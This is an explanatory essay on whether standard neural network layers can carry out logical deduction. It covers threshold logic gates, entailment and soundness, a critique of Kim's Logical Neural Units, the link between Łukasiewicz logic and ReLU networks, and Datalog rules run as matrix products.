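# Can standard neural network layers support deduction and logical consistency?

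## What a neural layer computes and what deduction requires

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Deduction means deriving conclusions that must be true whenever the premises are true. Researchers disagree about whether these networks can support it. Some argue that multiplying and adding don't guarantee valid conclusions, or answers that can all be true together, and that the layer itself has to change. Others have used these same layers to build networks that deduce without error, or have trained networks that learned to deduce.

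### Units, layers and logic gates

A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ has one weight for each input, w₁, …, wₙ, and one further number b, the bias. It computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and outputs f(z). The sum of products is the inner product of the weights and the inputs, and f is the activation function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 the inner product is 0.37, the bias brings it to 0.87, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns that into 0.70.

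A standard layer is a set of such units side by side, all with the same inputs. With the weights of each unit as one row of a matrix W, and the biases as a vector b, the whole layer is

y = f(Wx + b)

where f acts on each entry separately. Common choices for f are the sigmoid and ReLU, which is max(0, z). The step function, which outputs 1 when z is above 0 and 0 otherwise, is the easiest to reason about. Some nonlinear f has to be there. Without it, two layers give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is just another matrix times x plus another constant vector, so a stack of any height would do no more than one layer.

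With the step function, single units compute the basic operations of logic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false.

| Gate | Weights | Bias | Value of z for each input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | −1.5 | 00: −1.5; 01: −0.5; 10: −0.5; 11: 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | −0.5 | 00: −0.5; 01: 0.5; 10: 0.5; 11: 1.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0.5 | 0: 0.5; 1: −0.5 | 1, 0 |

The numbers are not special. Any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives AND with the same weights, and Jurafsky and Martin use −1. The idea is older than the computers that now run it: McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the firing of an idealised neuron as a proposition and showed how to wire such neurons into nets for OR, AND and AND-NOT. (Their neurons could not fire without excitation, so a bare NOT, which has to output 1 when its input is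 silent, fell outside the scheme. A positive bias supplies it.)

Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and no single threshold unit can compute it. Suppose a unit that outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 did compute XOR. The input 00 must give 0, so b ≤ 0. The inputs 10 and 01 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding those two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, and the unit outputs 1 for the input 11, where XOR is 0. Geometrically, a threshold unit divides the plane of inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this sort in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, many readers wrongly took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

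Adding a second layer makes it possible to compute XOR. XOR is "x₁ OR x₂, and not both", so one hidden unit can compute OR, another can compute "not both" (weights −1 and −1, bias 1.5), and an output unit can take the AND of the two. Jurafsky and Martin show a version with ReLU units, taken from an earlier textbook. Its hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂). For 00 the hidden values are 0 and 0, for 01 and 10 they are 1 and 0, and for 11 they are 2 and 1, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The hidden layer maps 01 and 10 to the same point, which lets a straight line separate them from 00 and 11 in the new coordinates.

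The same method works for every function from true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output. For three inputs, a unit with weights 1, −1 and 1 and bias −1.5 outputs 1 only on the row 1, 0, 1. A network with one such hidden unit for each row where the function should be true, and an output unit that computes the OR of them, is correct on every row. This proves that suitable weights exist, but it is a poor way to build a network because the number of rows doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs.

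Units in trained networks pass on real numbers, not just 0 and 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) proves that ReLU networks with rational weights match certain fuzzy logics in expressive power, once the values have been rescaled. In a fuzzy logic, the truth value of a formula can be any number from 0 to 1. The correspondence between layers and logical formulas therefore does not depend on the step function, but without it the formulas are no longer those of ordinary two-valued logic.

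### Transformers and chain of thought

The transformer, the network behind current language models, combines standard layers with an operation called attention. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the input as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector. At every position, three learned matrices turn that vector into a query, a key and a value. Attention scores an earlier position by taking the inner product of its key with the current position's query and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For example, among the six scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, the score of 3.2 receives a weight of 0.74. The output of attention is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its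 weight. This output passes through a standard layer, then through a second matrix and bias with no activation function, which completes one block. A model may stack 12 to 96 such blocks or more, and at the top another matrix and another softmax give a probability for every possible next token.

Attention differs slightly from a standard layer because both vectors in its inner products depend on the input, whereas a standard layer multiplies its inputs by weights that stay the same for every input. Attention can therefore route information differently for different texts, for instance from a rule to whichever fact matches its condition. It still uses inner products and fixed nonlinear functions, which is why arguments about standard layers usually cover transformers too.

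A language model produces text one token at a time. The surrounding program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and those steps become part of the input for later passes. Take the premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A". Once the text contains "so B", the pass that has to produce C needs to apply only one rule. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed number of layers also fixes how many sequential steps a single pass can perform, while every written token adds another pass. However, wrong steps become part of the input in the same way as right ones.

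### Entailment, soundness, completeness and consistency

A proposition is a statement that is true or false, such as "the pump is running". Words like "and", "or" and "not" build larger propositions from smaller ones. Each stands for a truth function, which means that the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole. The gates in the table above are also truth functions. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives "necessarily" as an example of a word that does not stand for a truth function. "2 + 2 = 4" and "someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia" are both true, but only the first remains true with "necessarily" in front of it.

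An assignment gives a truth value to each simple proposition and so describes one possible state of the world. Let P be "the pump is running" and Q be "the warning lamp is lit". There are four assignments, and logicians count "if P then Q" as false only in the one where the pump is running and the lamp is not lit.

| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
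| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the standard definition, given in *Review of Propositional Logic, Part 3*, premises entail a conclusion if every assignment of truth values that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. For example, "if P then Q" and P together entail Q, because both premises are true only when P and Q are both true.

The premises "if P then Q" and Q do not entail P, even when all three statements are true. If the pump is running (P) and the lamp is lit (Q), all three correctly evaluate to true. But in the third row the lamp is lit and the pump is off (someone may have pressed the test button), so both premises are true and P is false. Evaluation under one assignment covers only one row, while entailment depends on all of them.

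A single threshold unit with weights −1 and 1 and bias 0.5 evaluates "if P then Q" correctly on every row of its truth table. But no unit whose inputs are the truth values of P and Q can decide whether Q follows from the premises, because the answer does not depend on those values. A network that deduces needs the premises themselves as input, in some encoding, and must give the right output for premises that were not in its training data. *Deep Deductive Reasoning is a Hard Deep Learning Problem*, by Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues, distinguishes classification, where the network receives premises and a candidate conclusion and outputs whether the conclusion follows, from generation, where it outputs the consequences itself. The paper also requires that a consistent change of names leave the result unchanged, which is trivial for any ordinary logic program. If Q follows from P and "if P then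 Q", the same must hold for any other two letters, including letters absent from the training data.

Checking every row settles entailment for propositional logic, but the number of rows grows quickly, and 30 simple propositions already have more than a billion assignments. The alternative is to derive conclusions by rules that depend only on the form of the sentences. The best known is modus ponens, which derives Q from "if P then Q" and P, regardless of how many other propositions there are. A procedure is sound if everything it derives follows from the premises, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes soundness as the guarantee that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a procedure that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every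 sentence is complete. Modus ponens by itself is sound but incomplete, because it cannot derive "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", even though "not P" follows from them.

According to Oxford University Press' *Propositional Logic*, a set of propositions is consistent when at least one row of their truth tables makes them all true. Any two of the statements "if P then Q", P and "not Q" can be true together, but all three cannot, so a test that compares a model's answers two at a time would miss the inconsistency. Consistency is weaker than accuracy, since a set of false statements can be consistent. Premises entail Q exactly when adding "not Q" to them makes an inconsistent set, so a procedure that always detects inconsistency can also decide what follows from the premises.

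### Representation, training and guarantee

When someone presents a neural network as an example of deduction, or as evidence against it, three separate questions arise:

- Can the network represent the deductive procedure, meaning that some setting of its weights carries it out?
- Does training find such a setting?
- Does anything guarantee that the results are right?

The existence of good weights does not settle either of the other two questions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on a finite set of examples, and the same layers with slightly different weights can compute a different function.

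For truth functions, the construction with one hidden unit per row of the truth table shows that the weights exist. Hitzler and colleagues consider a harder logic, SROIQ, which underlies a web standard for describing concepts and their relations. Circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the input cannot decide what follows in SROIQ. If neural networks resemble such circuits, as theorists commonly assume, then training cannot help, because no correct network of that size exists. This limit is not specific to inner products, since an ordinary program cannot solve every SROIQ problem quickly either.

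Existence theorems also reveal little about learning. Yang's course slides *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* (Georgetown University, 2025) loosely state the universal approximation theorem as the claim that one hidden layer is enough "to represent (not learn)" an approximation of any function. Jurafsky and Martin likewise note that they stipulated the weights of their XOR network, whereas real networks get theirs from training. For some logics, there is a provable obstacle to training. Suppose that a problem takes exponential time to solve, but that a program could quickly generate correct training examples for it and that fast training on those examples gave a perfect network. Generating the examples, training the network and running it would then solve the problem quickly, which is impossible. Hitzler and colleagues conclude that for such problems either generating the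 data or learning from it must be slow. They extend the argument to approximately correct networks for SROIQ. If training uses only polynomial time and a polynomial amount of data, no procedure limited to polynomial memory can generate the examples. These results concern hard logics and leave open what training achieves on easier ones. Hitzler and colleagues also compared twelve trained systems for logics of varying difficulty, none of them a large language model, and the results were mixed. Several reached at least 95% accuracy, but only one transferred well to new vocabularies, with accuracies between 52% and 96%, and it could classify conclusions but not generate them.

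A network with a high score is still unsound if it draws even one false conclusion from true premises. The strongest guarantee is structural, meaning that a property holds for every setting of the weights because of how the network is built. For example, softmax outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The XOR network's correctness is not guaranteed in this way, since changing its output weight from −2 to −1.5 makes it output 0.5 instead of 0 for the input 11. With the original weights, it is certain to be right on true-or-false inputs because there are only four, and all of them can be checked. Larger networks need another source of certainty, such as a mathematical proof about one particular set of weights or a separate program that checks each answer before anyone relies on it.

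## The argument that inner products and activations are not enough

Kim (2025) argues in *Standard Neural Computation Alone Is Insufficient for Logical Intelligence* that inner products and activation functions are good at finding patterns in data but lack the structural guarantees that deduction and logical consistency need. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related complaint about systematic generalisation in 1988. Kim proposes replacing some standard layers with Logical Neural Units, which compute approximate versions of AND, OR and NOT.

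The argument starts from the universal approximation theorem, the usual reason for thinking that a network can compute almost anything. Kim gives four reasons why the theorem does not secure logic:

- It covers continuous functions, while logical operations are discrete.
- It provides approximations, while logic needs exact outputs.
- It applies to bounded domains, while a statement that begins "for every x" may range over infinitely many things.
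- Gradient training, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, does not make a network sound.

For truth functions, the objections about discreteness and exactness are mistaken. The points about unbounded domains and training are correct, but they also apply to Kim's own units.

### What the universal approximation theorem covers

Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as the cube of all points whose n coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and let f be a continuous function from K to the real numbers. According to the theorem, for every ε > 0 there is a network φ with one hidden layer such that

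|f(x) − φ(x)| < ε for every x in K.

The network may need arbitrarily many hidden units and must use a suitable activation function, such as sigmoid or ReLU. The theorem concerns only what a network can represent. Even if it did not apply to logic, networks might still compute logical functions for some other reason.

The universal approximation theorem does apply to truth functions. A truth function of n inputs is defined only at the 2ⁿ corners of the unit cube, and a continuous function can extend it to the rest of the cube. For XOR, one such function is x + y − 2xy, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners. An approximation with ε = 0.4 puts each corner value either below 0.4 or above 0.6, so rounding recovers the exact truth function.

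ReLU units can also do without the rounding, in a version of the construction with one hidden unit per true row. For the row 1, 0, 1, the unit

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

outputs exactly 1 on that row and exactly 0 on the other seven. The sum of such units gives the function exactly. Kim also calls neural versions of logical operations inefficient, and a unit for every true row certainly is. But many truth functions need far fewer. The AND of 20 inputs needs one unit, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19).

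Continuity does matter when the inputs are real numbers and the logic starts with a cut-off. No continuous network can exactly match the function that is 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, because that function jumps at 0.5. Two ReLU units can come close, since ReLU(100x − 50) − ReLU(100x − 51) rises from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.51 and is correct everywhere else. Kim's units are also continuous, so they can't reproduce the jump either.

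Kim is right about unbounded domains. Suppose that a ReLU network receives a whole number n as its only input and should output 1 if n is even and 0 if n is odd. The graph of such a network consists of finitely many straight pieces. Beyond some point it is therefore a single straight line, which can't keep alternating between 1 and 0. (Giving the network the digits of n makes the problem trivial, but then the number of inputs limits the size of n.)

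It is less clear how much this matters for deduction. There are infinitely many multiples of 4, but the statement that they are all even is a finite string of symbols, and so is its proof. A network could likewise reason about infinite domains by working on sentences. The premises and the proof would still have no upper limit on their length. A standard layer has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot take in premises of every length in one pass, but the universal approximation theorem does not apply to what a network can do over many passes.

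Kim is also right that trained outputs may come close to the correct logical values without reaching them. A sigmoid unit with finite weights never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Rounding can fix this, but it can't fix a network that has learned the wrong function, and a network with low error on its training examples may still be wrong on other inputs. However, this objection applies to any layer whose weights come from reducing the error on a sample, whether or not the layer uses inner products.

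### Logical Neural Units

A Logical Neural Unit takes inputs between 0 and 1, which it treats as degrees of truth. It first multiplies each input by a weight, zᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, and then combines the results with one of two formulas:

soft-OR(z) = Σ softmax(βz)ᵢ · zᵢ

soft-AND(z) = Σ softmax(−βz)ᵢ · zᵢ

The softmax function supplies the shares, as it does in attention. In soft-OR the largest zᵢ gets the largest share, and in soft-AND the smallest does. The number β controls how strongly. For x = (0.9, 0.2), with both weights equal to 1, the formulas give:

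| β | soft-AND | soft-OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

When β = 0, soft-AND and soft-OR are both plain averages of their inputs. As β grows, soft-AND approaches the minimum and soft-OR the maximum, which are the AND and OR of Gödel fuzzy logic. Negation is 1 − x. A layer computes several soft-ANDs and soft-ORs side by side, each with its own weights. Kim prefers these formulas to the plain minimum and maximum because they are smooth, which suits gradient training, and have learnable weights. Despite the call for a fundamental rethink, the new units would replace only selected layers, and attention would stay.

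The units still use inner products. Each formula multiplies shares by values and adds up the products, as attention does, and Kim notes the similarity. Their outputs are also not exact. With both weights equal to 1, soft-AND(1, 0) is 1/(1 + e^β), which is 0.27 for β = 1 and about 0.00005 for β = 10 but never 0. The ordinary unit ReLU(x + y − 1) gives exactly 0 for the same inputs, so it meets Kim's demand for exact outputs better than the unit meant to replace it.

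The weights cause a more serious problem. According to Kim, low weights let the units filter out irrelevant inputs. In the matrix formulas in Kim's appendix, however, each input is multiplied by its weight before soft-AND approximates the minimum. A weight of 0 therefore turns the input into a 0, and the AND of anything with 0 is close to 0. With β = 10 and both weights equal to 1, the soft-AND of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.83. Adding a third input with weight 0 lowers the result to 0.0004, whatever that input's value. A weight of 0 filters out an input only in soft-OR, because a 0 hardly affects a maximum.

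Small weights have a similar effect. If the weights are 1 and 0.3, the soft-AND of two completely true inputs is close to 0.3 for large β. The appendix also places no restriction on the sign of the weights, and a negative weight takes values out of the range from 0 to 1. The output lies between the smallest and the largest zᵢ for every setting, but this structural guarantee is far too weak to ensure that the unit computes AND.

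Kim tests the idea on one formula, "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃". Each example consists of three random numbers between 0 and 1. To find the correct answer, Kim counts a number above 0.5 as true and any other as false. Kim trains five networks on 20 examples for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and tests them on 200 more. Two have a layer of Logical Neural Units followed by a standard output layer, and one of these also has a negation unit. The other three have only standard layers.

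| Hidden layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 77.4% |
| ReLU units | 80.2% |
| GeLU units (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 80.3% |
| Logical Neural Units | 84.7% |
| Logical Neural Units with negation | 84.7% |

All the networks reached 100% on the training examples. The standard deviations were between 1.4 and 1.8 points, and the gap between the logical units and the best ordinary ones is about nine of the 200 test examples. Kim describes each network as having a single hidden unit, but the networks have 90 to 110 parameters. One ordinary unit with three inputs, plus an output unit, would have only six parameters, so "unit" must mean something larger.

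The experiment is a weak test of logic. If the networks had received the rounded inputs, there would have been only eight different inputs, and 20 random examples would on average have covered 93% of the test cases. A network with a perfect training score would have got all of those right. The lower scores in the table imply that the networks received the unrounded numbers and had to learn the cut-offs. In the cube of possible inputs, the region where the answer is "true" has flat sides parallel to the axes. Minimum and maximum produce regions of this shape directly, whereas ordinary units have to combine several pieces to form one. This gives the logical units an advantage when examples are scarce, but the advantage comes from how Kim's task divides up the real numbers. On true-or-false inputs, a single threshold unit with weights 1, 1 and −2 and bias −0.5 computes the whole formula. The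 task was also only to evaluate one fixed formula, so no network had to derive anything from premises.

Kim acknowledges that Logical Neural Units handle only propositional logic and cannot express "for every x" or "there is an x". They therefore do not help with unbounded domains, which were an objection to standard layers. Kim also acknowledges that the units are not guaranteed to be sound or complete, and suggests that future work might add a proof checker compatible with gradient training. Kim regards chain of thought as a heuristic because no part of the architecture guarantees that the written steps are consistent, but Logical Neural Units are also a heuristic by that standard.

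### Łukasiewicz logic in ReLU units

Kim expects critics to reply that a large enough network can approximate logical functions, and answers that this requires far more data and produces networks that are hard to understand and repair. A stronger reply comes from the logics Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s, which allow truth values between true and false. In the version that uses all real numbers from 0 to 1, a few ReLU units compute each operation exactly.

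| Operation | Truth value | With ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | max(0, x + y − 1) | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x or y | min(1, x + y) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
| not x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| if x then y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − ReLU(x − y) |
| minimum of x and y | min(x, y) | y − ReLU(y − x) |
| maximum of x and y | max(x, y) | x + ReLU(y − x) |

When the inputs are 0 or 1, the first four rows are the ordinary truth functions. The last two rows contain the functions that Kim's soft-AND and soft-OR units approximate, and standard layers compute these functions exactly.

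In one of Kim's illustrations, an ordinary ReLU unit computes half of the Łukasiewicz AND, max(0, x + y − 1), although Kim concludes that the ordinary units do not behave like logical functions. The illustration compares single units whose weights are all 0.5, so with a bias of −0.5 the ordinary unit computes ReLU(0.5x + 0.5y − 0.5). With the same weights, the logical unit computes approximately half of min(x, y), which is also a fuzzy conjunction.

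Neither kind of AND keeps every law of two-valued logic. Suppose P has a truth value of 0.6. With the minimum, "P and P" is 0.6, as it should be, but "P and not P" is 0.4, so a contradiction is partly true. With the Łukasiewicz AND, "P and not P" is always 0, but "P and P" is only 0.2. Ten premises with a truth value of 0.9 each have a minimum of 0.9 but a Łukasiewicz conjunction of 0. The Łukasiewicz AND therefore has an advantage for logical consistency, while the minimum looks safer for combining many uncertain premises.

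The match between Łukasiewicz logic and ReLU networks extends from single operations to whole networks. Robert McNaughton proved that a function from the unit cube to the numbers between 0 and 1 is the truth function of some Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute functions of this kind. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) proves that every Łukasiewicz formula has such a network that computes its truth function, and that every such network whose outputs stay between 0 and 1 computes the truth function of some formula.

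Going from a formula to a network is easy, because layers can be stacked in the same way as operations can be nested. In the other direction, Zhang and Bölcskei first replace each ReLU unit with units that clip their output to the range from 0 to 1. They write σ for the clipping function. They then turn the units into formulas one at a time, removing one variable at a time. If a unit computes σ(f), and g is f with one copy of x₁ taken away, then

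σ(f) = (σ(g) or x₁) and σ(g + 1).

They work through the example σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), the unit used above for the row 1, 0, 1. Taking away x₁ gives "(σ(x₃ − x₂ − 1) or x₁) and σ(x₃ − x₂)". Since x₃ − x₂ is never more than 1, the first σ is always 0, which leaves "x₁ and σ(x₃ − x₂)". The remaining σ is "x₃ and not x₂", so the whole unit is "x₁ and x₃ and not x₂", which describes the row exactly. Finally, they substitute the first layer's formulas for the variables in the second layer's formulas, and so on up to the output.

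Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights, but Zhang and Bölcskei extend the match to rational weights by adding division by whole numbers to the logic, and to real weights by adding multiplication by any number from 0 to 1. Other researchers had found similar matches for networks with clipped units. Zhang and Bölcskei keep the network's inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, but in 2026 Heiman and colleagues let them be of any size. Their logic replaces division with a constant for every rational truth value, and these constants serve as the network's weights and biases.

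*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) shows that plain Łukasiewicz logic is enough for rational weights if side conditions accompany the formula. For instance, to express the value 1/3, the paper requires a variable Z to have the same truth value as "not (Z or Z)", so z = 1 − 2z and z = 1/3. The size of the result grows only polynomially with the network, whereas earlier methods could produce exponentially large results.

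The size of the extracted formula matters for Kim's complaint that networks are opaque. In Zhang and Bölcskei's method, a single unit with 20 weights of 1 or −1 can need a formula with up to 2²⁰ − 1 variable occurrences, which is more than a million. The length also depends on the network's shape. For a zigzag function that goes up and down 2ˢ⁻¹ times, they extract a formula of length 4ˢ from a deep network, which is 64 for s = 3. The length grows doubly exponentially if the network has only one hidden layer. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to read large formulas. They see a more immediate use in formal verification, where a program checks whether a network has a required property, for example that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

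### From truth functions to deduction

The match with Łukasiewicz logic counters the claim that inner products and activations cannot represent logical functions, but it does not show that a network reasons soundly. It covers every ReLU network with outputs between 0 and 1, including those that give wrong answers, because the formula describes how the output depends on the input, not whether the output is correct. For example, a network might be given encoded premises and a candidate conclusion, and be expected to output 1 only if the conclusion follows. If it always outputs 1, it matches the formula "x or not x", yet it accepts every conclusion, including those that do not follow from the premises.

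*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on the cube exactly when the formula of one can be derived from the formula of the other using the axioms of the logic. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are the same function, though one network has two hidden layers and the other has one. Deriving one formula from the other is real deduction about networks, but it is done by people or by a program that applies the axioms, while the networks themselves only turn inputs into outputs.

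Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, describe a system that does deduce, and its neurons are standard units. Kim prints their formula in a survey of earlier work and counts dependence on perceptron-style units as a weakness. The neuron for AND computes

f(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

where f is an activation function, such as clipping to the range from 0 to 1, and β is now a bias. Multiplying out the sum gives f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β − Σ wᵢ), which is an inner product of inputs and weights, plus a constant, inside an activation function. With β and all the weights equal to 1 and two inputs, it is the Łukasiewicz AND. Unlike in soft-AND, a weight of 0 here really does remove an input, because the weight multiplies the input's distance from 1.

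The neuron behaves logically because its weights are restricted. If only 1 counts as true and only 0 as false, it is enough for β to be at least 1 and every weight to be at least β. When all the inputs are 1, the sum is 0 and the output is f(β) = 1. When at least one input is 0, the sum is at least β and the output is 0. The neuron therefore computes AND on true-or-false inputs for every permitted setting of the weights. Limiting the weights is thus enough to provide the kind of structural guarantee that Kim finds missing from standard layers. The drawback is that the limit rules out a weight of 0. Riegel and colleagues avoid this with an activation function that changes shape with the weights, which goes beyond a standard layer.

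A network of such neurons evaluates formulas. To derive conclusions, Riegel and colleagues store a lower and an upper bound on the truth value of every proposition and formula. Where nothing is known, the bounds are 0 and 1. An upward pass computes the bounds of each formula from the bounds of its parts. A downward pass computes the bounds of one part from those of the formula and its other parts.

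Modus ponens shows why the downward pass is sound. Suppose x is at least L₁ and "if x then y" is at least L₂. The truth value of "if x then y" is never more than 1 − x + y, so y is at least L₂ + x − 1, and therefore at least L₁ + L₂ − 1. The unit ReLU(L₁ + L₂ − 1) thus carries out a step of deduction by computing a correct lower bound for y. The same unit computes the Łukasiewicz AND when its inputs are truth values. The arithmetic is identical, so the soundness of the deduction comes from the proof about what the numbers represent.

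The passes repeat, and a new bound replaces an old one only if it is tighter. Riegel and colleagues prove that the process settles to within any chosen margin in finite time. A lower bound above the upper bound reveals a contradiction in the premises. On a benchmark with 102,707 facts about a fictional university, the system answered all 14 queries completely and without errors. Riegel and colleagues also tested it on common-sense reasoning problems from a library for theorem provers, leaving out those with functions or equality, which it could not handle. The system proved all 25 remaining problems within seconds. People or existing databases had supplied the formulas, which determined the network's neurons and their connections.

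Bounds on single formulas miss some conclusions. In two-valued logic, "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R" together imply R. But if nothing is known about P, Q and R separately, their lower bounds stay at 0 and their upper bounds at 1. "P or Q" can't raise the lower bound of P while Q might be true, or that of Q while P might be true. The procedure misses R because it never considers the case where P is true together with the case where Q is true.

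In *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020) explain what bounds on individual formulas leave out. Suppose "A or B" has the value 0.5 in the logic where OR is the maximum. Then A and B are each at most 0.5, but those bounds also allow both values to be 0.3, which would make "A or B" 0.3. The missing information concerns A and B jointly, and in Łukasiewicz logic no finite combination of statements about A alone and B alone can express it. Fagin and colleagues therefore use statements about several formulas at once, each of which lists the possible combinations of values. They give one axiom and a few inference rules for these statements, and prove that the system is sound and complete for all the common logics with real truth values, with or without weights. To decide in practice what follows from given premises in Łukasiewicz logic,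 they use linear programming, a standard optimisation method that involves no neural network.

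## A logic program run as matrix products

Deduction with simple if-then rules about named things needs only a matrix product and a step function, repeated until the result stops changing. These rules are written in Datalog, a small language for databases and logic programming.

A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. A fact states that a relation holds between named things: Parent(Alice, Bob) means that Alice is a parent of Bob. A rule has variables, which can stand for anything the program names. Two rules define "ancestor":

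Ancestor(x, z) ← Parent(x, z)

Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Parent(y, z)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Ancestor appears on both sides of the second rule, so each conclusion can become a condition for the next one. Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts repeatedly until nothing new follows. Krötzsch explains in *Modern Datalog* that this process always ends after finitely many steps, with the same set of facts whatever the order of the steps.

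### Rules as sums of products

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, observed that a Datalog rule is a sum of products followed by a step function, and repeated the point in the journal version, *Tensor logic* (2026). To see why, write the Parent relation as a matrix P with one row and one column for each person. The entry P_xy is 1 if x is a parent of y and 0 otherwise. A matrix A does the same for Ancestor. (A relation between three things needs an array with three indices. The general name for such arrays is tensors.) The second rule makes x an ancestor of z if some y satisfies both conditions, so compute

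Σ_y A_xy P_yz

Each product is 1 only when both conditions hold, so the sum counts the people who link x to z. This sum is the inner product of a row of A and a column of P. The step function H is an activation function that turns every positive count into 1.

Forward chaining starts with A(0) = P, which takes care of the first rule, and then repeats

A(t+1) = H(A(t) + A(t)P).

Suppose that Alice is a parent of Bob, Bob of Carol, and Carol of Dave.

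| Pass | New ancestor pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alice–Bob, Bob–Carol, Carol–Dave | 3 |
| 1 | Alice–Carol, Bob–Dave | 5 |
| 2 | Alice–Dave | 6 |
| 3 | none, so the process stops | 6 |

Alice's row of A has one entry each for Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and starts as (0, 1, 0, 0). The first pass changes it to (0, 1, 1, 0). The second pass gives the sums (0, 1, 2, 1), where Carol's entry is 2 because she was already in the row and is derived again through Bob. H reduces the 2 to 1, giving (0, 1, 1, 1), which the third pass leaves unchanged.

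For a single row a, the update is H(a + aP), which equals H(a(I + P)), where I is the identity matrix. This is a standard layer with weights I + P and no bias. The weights encode the facts about parents, and the input a lists Alice's known descendants.

### Why the result is sound and complete

All entries are 0 or 1, so H only needs to separate sums of 0 from sums of at least 1. A new 1 for x and z appears only if some y has A_xy = 1 and P_yz = 1, which are the two conditions of the rule. The process is sound because it starts from given facts and each new entry follows from earlier ones by the rule. It also has to stop, because four people form only 16 ordered pairs and no pass changes a 1 back to 0.

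To show completeness, suppose the final matrix has a 0 for some pair, and imagine a world where the ancestor pairs are exactly those with a 1. All the facts are true in that world, and so are both rules, because another pass adds no pairs. The premises can therefore be true when the pair with the 0 are not ancestor and descendant, so the premises do not imply that they are. *Datalog*, a chapter of a database textbook, establishes the general result that, for every Datalog program, the facts that have a proof are the smallest set that satisfies the rules.

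A 0 means only that a conclusion does not follow from the program. The final matrix has a 0 for Dave as an ancestor of Alice, but the premises don't entail that the statement is false, because no rule in the program prevents ancestry from running in a circle. Reading 0 as "false" requires the further assumption that the program leaves out no true facts. Plain Datalog can't contradict itself, because it can't express "not". All its rules are satisfied by a world in which every relation holds between everyone. The matrix method therefore resolves the complaint about soundness but avoids the problem of logical consistency.

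The guarantee holds for every matrix P of 0s and 1s, but not for every setting of the weights. If training left a weight of 0.01 where there should be a 0, H could turn it into a 1, and later passes would use the false ancestor as a premise.

### Earlier networks for logic programs

In 1994, Hölldobler and Kalinke built threshold networks that compute one step of any logic program without variables. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda describe the construction in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*. Each proposition has an input unit and an output unit. Each rule has a hidden unit that computes the AND of the rule's conditions, some of which may be negated, and each output unit computes the OR of all the rules for its proposition. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs gives forward chaining.

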